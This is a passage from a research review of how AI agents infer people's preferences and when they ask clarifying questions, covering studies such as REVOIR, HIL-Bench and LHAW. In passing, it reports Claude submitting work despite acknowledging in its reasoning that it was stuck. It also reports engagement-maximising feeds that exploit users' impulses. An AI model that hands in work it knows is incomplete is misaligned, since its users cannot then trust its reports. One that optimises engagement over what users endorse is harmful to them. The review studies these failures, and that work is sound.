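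All these scores measure agreement with a person's later choices, so a bias that she repeats counts as a preference. Suppose a woman always pays too much for certainty, regrets it, and tells the agent to take whichever lottery pays more on average. An agent that copies her mistake will score better than one that follows her instruction. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because she gives too much weight to the present. Many of the new problems were also slight variations on the old ones, which helps an agent that learns from past choices. The experiment doesn't show which kind of evidence would be more useful for an unfamiliar decision.

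### What people say matters to them

Settings pages often ask people which considerations matter to them. That question is harder to answer than one about what they want, because people have to know what drives their own choices.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine receiving 16 messages. The messages differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Each person saw 15 pairs of messages and chose the one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. Afterwards, people ranked the four considerations. Urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. But urgency had no correlation with how strongly people preferred help with a message, while effort had a correlation of 0.597.

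Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with simple rules. A rule that weighted the four considerations by people's rankings was right 57.7% of the time. That was slightly worse than giving them equal weights, at 58.9%, and significantly worse than using weights taken from people's choices, at 61.3%.

The evidence is weaker than Lai and colleagues suggest when they call this a complete inversion of people's preferences. People ranked effort almost as high as urgency, and the rule turned this small difference into weights of 30% for effort and 40% for urgency. The best rule had an advantage because its weights came from the participants' own comparisons, although a model tested on comparisons not used to fit it also reached 60.5%. The correlations cover only 16 imaginary emails. Urgency may also matter only in some situations. People seemed to want help with urgent messages mainly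 when these were routine, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

People mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the explanations they wrote right after a choice, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and that needing to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. If they are right, an agent may get a more accurate explanation by asking people about a choice they have just made than about their choices in general.

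A larger study suggests that the gap between words and choices depends partly on how researchers measure it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The dataset's 1,396 participants first said how important they found seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then rated answers from 21 language models, and the analysis included 29,347 of these answers. Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale.

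Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text itself, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words to estimate how factual and informative an answer was. On such measures, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reward it noticeably more, with an average effect of only 0.08 points. The effect rose to 0.93 points when the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model's answers were. People's stated priorities were therefore related to their ratings, but the link was with qualities that readers perceive rather than features that a program can easily count.

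People perceived longer answers as more factual, so someone who says she wants facts and rates long answers highly may be treating length as a sign of factual content. An agent that learned only from her ratings might pad its answers without giving her any more facts.

Specific requests were more informative about length than general priorities were. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations. But a general model with no information about the individual correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred 65.8% of the time, and adding that person's specific feedback raised this by only 0.13 percentage points. A better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they valued length, but a typical participant had only six conversations,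 too few to measure this well.

### When choices mislead

The studies so far measure people's words by how well they match choices or ratings, so they can't show when the choices are worse evidence than the words. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

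They build a model of someone scrolling through an online feed. Her forward-looking side, "system 2", decides whether to open the app and gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. Her impulsive side, "system 1", reacts only to the item in front of her. With probability p, that item is tempting enough to keep her there even when system 2 would like to leave. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. On average, this gives:

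items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items she wants to see and the second covers those she sees because she can't stop. If the total value would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. With invented numbers (v = 3 and W = 1), four versions of the feed compare as follows:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Value to her |
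|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More that she wants to see | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Even harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of a user's sessions can't tell whether it has made the feed better for her or harder to leave. If it keeps making the feed more tempting without making it more valuable, her sessions get longer until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the feed with the longest sessions is worth nothing to her overall. The platform in the model wants to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on wanting to sell advertising.

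Longer sessions can still be good evidence if no item is very hard to resist and all items have about the same value. A feed that maximises session length is then nearly the best one for the user. If tempting items are also more enjoyable, adding some of them helps up to a point. Session length can mislead even without temptation, for example if a platform replaces a short instructional video with a long series that teaches the same thing.

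To find out which situation it is in, a platform could ask people after a session whether they were happy with how they spent the time, or how long they had meant to stay. It could also look at whether people come back, because system 2 makes that decision in the model. These checks assume that system 2's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make this assumption. It is one of the normative assumptions that, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

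Evidence from real platforms also shows that clicks can be a poor guide to what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The algorithm promoted emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked for them. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but possibly increased content that users already agreed with, so a feed that follows what people say they want may have its own bias.

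*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) discusses an audit of Facebook that found a similar conflict. In the United States, Facebook's main feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Yet when researchers asked users how much they wanted to see the posts, users rated both groups' posts about equally.

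Two other findings count against the possibility that users said this only because it sounds better. The audit found no such bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where users choose more deliberately. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Both findings fit the idea that quick clicks come from a habit users would not endorse if they thought about it. An agent that finds a conflict between someone's words and her choices could look for choices she made more carefully.

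### Trusting choices, trusting words or explaining both

Lai and colleagues recommend that writing assistants learn from people's choices, including which suggestions they accept and how often they override them, instead of relying on a settings page. This suits people who find their preferences hard to describe, but it fails when people regularly choose what they don't want.

Others give more weight to what people say after some thought, as Milli and colleagues did when they ranked tweets by stated preferences. This protects people from some of their impulses, but the agent may then rely on incomplete instructions, mistaken explanations or answers that merely sound good. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also point out that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people are well practiced and the setting is predictable.

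Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that an agent should try to infer the mental state behind behaviour. They call this an *inversion problem* and compare it to sonar. A submarine commander can't see outside, but can work out how far away an object is from the time its echo takes to return, because physics explains how sound travels through water. Similarly, an agent needs a model of behaviour that includes habits and impulses before it can work backwards from clicks and purchases to the mental state behind them.

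The same problem arises with expert judgements. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and a program that learns to predict their diagnoses will learn those errors too. To correct for tiredness, developers would need to know how long the radiologist had been working, which they typically don't record.

An agent can improve its inferences without a complete theory of the mind. It can compare behaviours that need different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end, and be more careful where they diverge. It can also survey a small number of people and apply what it learns to others like them. Search engines, for example, already correct for people's tendency to click on the top results even when better ones are further down. They treat a click on the first result as weaker evidence that someone wanted it.

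Kleinberg and Mullainathan say they know of no formal method that combines psychology and machine learning to solve inversion problems. Psychologists can often say which way a habit pushes people's choices, but an agent also needs to know how strongly. The agent also needs a definition of preferences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define them as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, but concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

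The man who asked for help with crisps shows how much these approaches can differ. An agent that trusts his choices would keep crisps in stock, and perhaps order bigger bags. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart pantry" that does this. Its owner had kept a few small bags of Doritos as a compromise with herself, but the pantry learned from what she ate and gradually replaced them with large ones. If an agent instead trusted the man's words, it would conclude that he wants no crisps at all and treat every purchase as a lapse, even years after he had changed his mind.

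An agent that tries to explain both could also consider that he wants to eat fewer crisps without giving them up. Suppose he plans the week's groceries every Sunday morning, when he isn't craving anything, and this week he includes a few small bags. With invented probabilities, the agent could reason as follows:

| What he wants | Probability before | Chance of buying a bag on a given evening | Chance of ordering small bags on Sunday | Probability after Sunday's order |
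|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stop altogether | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| To eat fewer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| To carry on as before | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.13 |

At first, stopping is the most likely goal because he asked for help with it. His evening purchases don't change the probabilities, just as with the tempted smoker. The Sunday order then makes eating fewer the most likely goal, which neither his request nor his evening purchases would have suggested alone. Whether the agent may refuse him a bag he asks for tonight is a separate question.

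An agent that underestimated the temptation would also make a mistake here. If it assumed that a man who wants to stop or cut down would buy a bag on only 30% of evenings, five purchases in a row after the same Sunday order would make it 83% sure that he wants to carry on as before.

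## Deciding whether to ask or to act

The agent that orders the man's groceries could ask him whether he wants to give up crisps or just eat fewer, instead of inferring it from his shopping alone. But he would have to stop what he was doing to answer, and that would waste his time if the agent would place the same order whatever he said.

### What a question is worth

The usual test for a question is its *value of information*, which is how much better the agent expects to act after learning the answer than before. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s:

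value of information = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent should ask if this is more than the question costs.

Suppose the team member tells the agent to keep only the latest version of each film on the shared drive. "Latest" could mean the version somebody edited most recently (probability 0.7) or the last one the client approved (0.3). Keeping the right versions is worth 1, and keeping the wrong ones is worth −2 because the agent permanently deletes the rest. Asking her which she means would settle the matter but subtract 0.2, mostly because it takes her time.

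- Acting on the likelier reading: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1
- Asking first: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The value of information is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, far more than 0.2, so the agent should ask.

Now suppose the agent's delete command moves files to a recycle bin, and she can fully correct a mistake, though doing so reduces the value of the outcome by 0.3. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.91, while asking is still worth 0.8, so the agent should act. A question subtracts 0.2 every time, but a correction is needed only 30% of the time, so it subtracts 0.09 on average. If the agent can choose between permanent deletion and the recycle bin, choosing the bin raises the expected value more than asking does, as long as somebody would notice a mistake.

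Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues restate a well-known result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer can't make a sensible agent worse off on average, because the agent can still do what it would have done without asking. This holds only if the agent interprets answers correctly and has the same options as before. The researchers also note that an answer is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing regardless.

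### Why reducing uncertainty is not the aim

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent is too unsure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and to ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. The prompt also tells the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any of the valid options, but the threshold doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

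The film example shows why that matters. Here are the values of acting and asking if the agent is more or less sure of the likelier reading:

| Probability of the likelier reading | Acting, if mistakes are permanent | Acting, if she can fix mistakes | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.985 | 0.8 |

If mistakes are permanent, the agent should ask unless it is more than about 93% sure what the person wants. If the person can fix mistakes, the agent should act even when both readings of the person's goal are equally likely.

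An agent that tries to reduce its uncertainty can also pick the wrong question. Such agents often choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the amount of uncertainty, in bits, that the answer should remove. Asking which version she means would remove 0.88 bits. Suppose the agent also thinks she is equally likely to want the space for a new project or to want a lower storage bill. Asking about that would remove a full bit, so the agent would ask it first, even though the answer wouldn't change which files it deletes.

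### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

Calculating the value of a question is easy with two readings and four invented numbers. Real requests don't come with a list of readings, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, has a language model supply one. The method dates from September 2026 and builds on the assistance game, with messages as some of the players' moves. One of the questions they discuss is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to several films. With invented scores and only three candidates, REVOIR would handle it like this:

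1. *It proposes candidate intents.* The language model reads the conversation and lists what the user could mean, here the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or the 1973 television film. (In the experiment on ambiguous questions it listed five.)
2. *It gives them weights.* The model scores from 0 to 10 how well each intent fits the conversation. Scores of 6, 3 and 1 become weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
3. *It estimates the value of acting.* The model drafts an answer, "Edmund Gwenn", and scores it against each intent. The answer is right for the 1947 film and wrong for the other two, so acting is worth 0.6.
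4. *It estimates the value of asking.* The model drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. If "Which version do you mean?" always leads to the right answer, asking is worth 1, minus the cost of the messages.
5. *It compares the two values.* Asking wins here, so REVOIR asks. After the real reply, it starts again from the first step.

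For questions like this one, the penalty for a message depends on how many words the user is willing to read and write per message. The penalty is 0 up to that limit and rises to 1 at twice the limit.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the expected value of the correction to the value of acting. It estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, which here is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the correction carries no penalty and always leads to the right answer, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. That is no worse than asking, so REVOIR answers without asking.

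The accuracy of these values depends on the model's guesses. If those guesses don't include the 1994 remake, REVOIR calculates no benefit from a question that would have brought it up. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that is useful only with a follow-up.

### How well REVOIR worked

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In the last two columns, the user could correct the answer, and "exchanges" counts the agent's questions plus the user's corrections:

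| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Exchanges, with corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Reasons in words, then asks or answers | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
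| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

With this model, REVOIR's main advantage was that it took less of the user's time. Its answers were only slightly better than the information-gain method's and about as good as the ordinary reasoning agent's. It was also the only method that needed fewer exchanges overall when the user could correct it, except at the smallest budget, where the number rose slightly.

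With a larger Llama model and GPT-5.4-mini, the ordinary reasoning agents asked very few questions, and REVOIR gave better answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to write a better answer without checking whether they need more information.

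That is sometimes a reasonable strategy. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite replied to the Santa question with a list of actors from several versions. When it reasoned more, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, but a user could easily find the right name in a short list. An agent that has to delete one version of a film can't cover several versions in this way.

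The second test used cooking tasks in a simulated home, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With no examples in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. With examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%. A model from earlier research, trained to ask questions in these tasks, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

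Both tests used simulated users. In a small check on the factual questions, nine people read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. Of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected, people would have accepted 10. Real users may therefore need fewer corrections than the simulation suggests, or may accept answers that don't match what they meant.

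### What agents do with incomplete requests

Most agents don't calculate the value of a question. They have to notice that a request is incomplete, ask something useful and then use the answer. To find out where they fail, researchers take tasks with complete instructions, remove some of the information, and let the agent recover it by asking a simulated user. (Unlike the hidden-goal benchmarks described earlier, these tests give credit for a good question.)

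*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 reports of software problems. GPT-4o shortened each report, often removing code and error messages, and then played the user, with access to the full report. None of the tested models asked anything unless the prompt encouraged it. Even with encouragement, most could not reliably tell a shortened report from a complete one. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84%, and no other model did nearly as well.

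When the prompt forced the models to ask, they did much better. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. So the main problem was failing to notice that details were missing, but Llama's questions were also often too vague to get those details. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway.

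If noticing missing information is the weak point, it may help to give that job to a separate agent. Edwards and Schuster tested this in *Ask or Assume* (2026), using an underspecified version of the same 500 problems and a simulated user. One agent looked for missing information while another wrote the code. Together they solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both. However, *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that the Ask or Assume approach often fails to ask necessary questions.

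Some gaps are hard to notice because they aren't visible in the request. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had trained annotators build three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Others contain contradictory instructions. A language model compared each of the agent's questions with a list of the gaps. It returned the prepared answer if the question matched one, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about:

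| Model | Database tasks: all information given | Had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Programming tasks: all information given | Had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |

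The drop in solved tasks overstates how bad the agents were at asking, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each gap would find all the gaps in a four-gap task only 13% of the time. But even the best models missed more than a third of the gaps in the database tasks and more than 60% in the programming tasks.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models mostly didn't notice the gaps and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Gemini found many of the gaps in the database tasks, but more than half of its questions there were irrelevant. Claude often noticed that something was missing but carried on. In 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

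When Elfeki and colleagues took away Claude's tools for exploring the database, the share of gaps Claude asked about fell from 63% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before starting work, as REVOIR did in the cooking tasks, would probably miss many such gaps.

Training can improve an agent's questions. Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap in the task, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. However, every task contained gaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would act without asking when a request is complete.

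### Asking too much, too little or too vaguely

An agent may notice missing information that doesn't affect the result. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two details, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer, from long tasks. They then ran agents on each incomplete task to see whether the missing information mattered. Agents always failed on some of the 285 resulting requests, had mixed results on others, and reliably filled the gap themselves on others. A language model that had the original request played the user and answered only questions about what was missing.

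The results for one group of 100 requests were as follows. The middle columns give the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, couldn't ask | Incomplete, could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
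| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every attempt, but its gain per question was less than half that of any of the other three models. Frequent questions did help it on another group of tasks, which involved repairing code. It asked in 81% of those attempts, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked questions on those tasks.

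*AM-Bench* (2026) explains that asking more questions doesn't always bring a larger overall gain, because the gain also depends on how much the missing information matters when the agent asks. In an invented example, an agent that asks in 80% of tasks, where the answers add 5 points on average, gains 4 points overall, while an agent that asks in only 20% of tasks, where the answers add 40 points on average, gains 8.

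In LHAW, a language model reviewed the agents' questions and found that the most common fault was asking several things at once. It also judged that agents misread the reply in 8% to 30% of the attempts in which they asked a question, depending on which model they ran on.

Vague wording in a request can be harder for an agent to handle than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often picked a file confidently, but they were more likely to notice that something was missing when the reference was deleted altogether. "Latest version" in the film example can mislead an agent in the same way, because it looks like a complete instruction.

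Agents that search for information have another way to avoid asking, which is to keep searching. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, took 211 questions that need several searches, most of them in Chinese, and made some steps ambiguous. They typically replaced an identifying detail with one that fits several people or things. A simulated user held a clue for each. The best of 11 models answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. For nine of the models, they also compared what happened at the same set of ambiguous steps:

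| What the agent did at an ambiguous step | Average success |
|---|---|
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues think an agent that keeps searching has often already seen several candidates, so it has detected the problem and fails by not asking. The comparison can't prove this, because the models chose when to search and may have searched longest at the hardest steps.

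Models that were better at noticing ambiguity didn't always ask better questions. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but about 90% of its questions got it past the ambiguous step. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, and about 61% of its questions did the same. Reminding the models that a question might be ambiguous made them much better at noticing ambiguity, but raised average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

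Tao and colleagues also report that more reasoning effort improved performance, which seems to conflict with the REVOIR experiments. Both findings may be right, because finding an answer over several searches takes more reasoning than answering one factual question. Extra effort could help with the searches even if it doesn't make an agent more willing to ask.

### What asking costs the person

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking a question. It interrupts someone doing something else, it can hold up the work until she replies, and too many questions make her trust the agent less. An agent can reduce the delay by first doing whatever the request calls for under every reading. In the film example, it could delete the drafts that are neither the most recently edited nor the last approved version, then ask about the rest.

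Agents ask fewer questions when they are told that the user is busy. In 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Its score for partial progress was 39.3% without questions, 56.0% with the executive and 64.9% with the waiting user. Whether the extra 142 questions were worth nearly nine points depends on the value of the user's time, which the study didn't measure.

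The wording of a question can also change the answer. If the agent asks "Shall I keep the most recently edited versions?", the team member may say yes because it sounds reasonable. Suppose she would say yes half the time even when she meant the versions the client approved. A yes should then raise the agent's confidence only from 70% to 82%, and asking is worth 0.35, compared with 0.8 for a neutral question. Asking "Do you mean the last version edited or the last one the client approved?" avoids the problem, unless she meant something else. REVOIR would have trouble detecting a leading question, because the simulated users it tests questions on already know what they want.

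Other answers mislead because the person is mistaken about the situation. Someone who thinks deleted files go to a recycle bin may agree to a permanent deletion. The agent can guard against this by saying in its question that it won't be able to recover the files. It can do less when people don't know their own preferences well, or when a shopper hasn't decided yet.

Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by having the simulated user sometimes give replies such as "I don't remember exactly" or "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR held up well even when most replies were like this, although it hadn't been designed to expect them. The ordinary reasoning agents gave worse answers as such replies became more common.

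If the team member replies "I don't know", this does little harm beyond the interruption. Even if she says it half the time, asking about the films is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.35, more than the 0.1 for acting. A confident guess is more dangerous. If she always answers but is wrong a quarter of the time, asking her is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.05, slightly less than acting. The agent could instead ask the editor, who probably knows which version the client approved.

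## Inferring the shared goal of a team

When an agent asks a film's editor which version the client approved, it treats the editor and the person who gave it the task as a team with one goal. It has to check that they do share one. If they do, nobody has to vote or compromise, but the agent still has to infer the goal from evidence spread across several people.

### What makes a goal shared

Several people can want the same thing without wanting it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses the philosopher John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who run to a shelter because it starts to rain. The same people could make exactly the same movements as a dance troupe performing there, and only in that case would they be acting together. On the shared drive, the editor and the designer might both spend Friday afternoon archiving finished projects,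 either because they are making room together for the next film or because each is reacting to a warning that the drive is nearly full.

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains shared intention through the plans of the individuals. Each person intends that *we* do something, and also intends that their detailed plans fit together. Two people who both mean to paint the house, one all green and the other all purple, don't share an intention to paint it. They must also be willing to adjust their plans when they clash, so plans that merely happen to match aren't enough. Their reasons can differ, as when members of rival parties pass a law together although each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

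Margaret Gilbert puts more weight on commitment, arguing that people share a goal once each has openly shown they are ready to commit to it with the others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* illustrates this with an exchange in which one person asks "Want to X?", another answers "Sure", and each may then rebuke the other for not doing their part. Gilbert adds that nobody can drop out or change the goal without everyone's agreement, a condition some philosophers find too strict.

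These accounts suggest that if the editor stops archiving halfway and the designer takes over the remaining folders, they were probably working together. An earlier message agreeing to do it would also be good evidence, as would a complaint when one of them stopped. On a Friday when everything goes smoothly and nobody writes anything, the agent may be unable to tell whether they are a team or two people who had the same idea.

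### Inferring each member's goal separately

One way to find a team's goal is to infer each member's goal and then check whether the goals fit together. Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2022), in *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, tested a version of this on simulated people who enter an office building and head for the lift or the stairs. Their program compares each person's moves with those that usually lead to certain landmarks, turns the similarities into probabilities, and groups people whose probabilities are alike. The program was much less accurate when it used the wrong number of groups.

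This method finds people who have the same goal, whether or not they are working together, so it would put everyone running from the rain into one group. It can also miss a team whose members divide the work. If the editor exports a film while the bookkeeper prepares the invoice, their actions look different, although both are trying to deliver the film by Friday.

To check whether the goals are compatible, the agent would have to model what the members believe about each other. The designer may not archive a folder because she thinks the editor will, while the editor leaves it because the designer usually does the archiving. Each may also have a view about what the other expects, and this reasoning can continue without a natural end. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built agents that keep separate representations of their own and others' beliefs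 and goals, and reason recursively about joint plans. They tested these agents in simulations of collision avoidance and foraging, which are much simpler than office work.

Looking at team members one at a time can also make a helpful action seem pointless. In *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022), two simulated agents have to press the same button, red or blue, and can communicate only through their movements. The short routes to both buttons run down the same corridor, so an agent's choice becomes clear only at its last move. When only one agent knows the right colour, it takes a route of five moves instead of three so that the other can recognise the goal earlier. An observer who assumed that each agent was taking its own shortest route would find this detour hard to explain.

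### Treating the team as one agent

The alternative is to imagine that a single mind with one goal controls every member. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) call this *joint planning*. This imaginary "team-agent" chooses the combination of actions with the highest total reward for the members, and each member carries out their part. An observer can then apply the formula for one person to the whole team. The observer doesn't need to consider what the members think about each other's thoughts, because the model contains only one mind.

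Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, used this model to combine what a team does with what its members say. In a two-player version of the gem puzzle, a robot helps a human get one of the four gems. The robot can't pick up gems, but it can unlock doors and hand over keys. The human may give it one instruction at the start. The observer's belief about the goal is then:

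P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π<sub>g</sub>) × ∏<sub>t</sub> P(a<sub>1,t</sub> | π<sub>g</sub>) P(a<sub>2,t</sub> | π<sub>g</sub>)

Here g is a gem, u is the instruction, a<sub>1,t</sub> and a<sub>2,t</sub> are the human's and the robot's moves, and π<sub>g</sub> is the team's joint plan for getting that gem. The Boltzmann rule gives the probabilities of the moves. To find the probability of the instruction, the program computes the best joint plan for the gem and picks out the robot's important actions, such as unlocking a door. It then uses the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely someone would be to request those actions in the words the human used.

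In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The other three gems and the robot are behind a red door and a blue door, with the red gem nearer the red door and the other two nearer the blue one. The human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. With invented probabilities, the calculation might be:

| Gem | Probability before | Chance of this instruction | Probability after it | Chance of a later step towards the blue gem | Probability after the step |
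|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The instruction leaves two gems as possible goals, and a single step then makes one of them more likely. Silence can also be evidence. The model assumes that the human speaks 95% of the time when the plan needs the robot's help and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If the human said nothing in this maze, the probability of the green gem would rise from 0.25 to 0.86.

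To test the model, Ying and colleagues showed 20 scenes to 120 people. Half of them saw the instructions and the moves, and the others saw only the moves. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.965 with people's judgements when both had the instructions and 0.925 when neither did. The researchers had chosen the goal in each scene, so they could also compare the inferences with the truth. The table shows the average probability given to the right gem:

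| Who inferred the goal | Before any moves | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, moves only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, moves only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Before anyone had moved, the instructions more than doubled the probability assigned to the right gem, but by the end they made almost no difference. To help a team, an agent needs to know the goal early, while there is work left to do.

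Ying and colleagues point out that if the human and the robot really had one mind, as the model assumes, the human would have no reason to give an instruction. They defend the model as a useful simplification, and suggest that members of a team may reason in a similar way, by asking what "we" must want. But the simplification causes problems when members misunderstand each other. If the robot mishears and fetches the red key, the model has to treat this as a random error or as evidence that the team wants the red gem.

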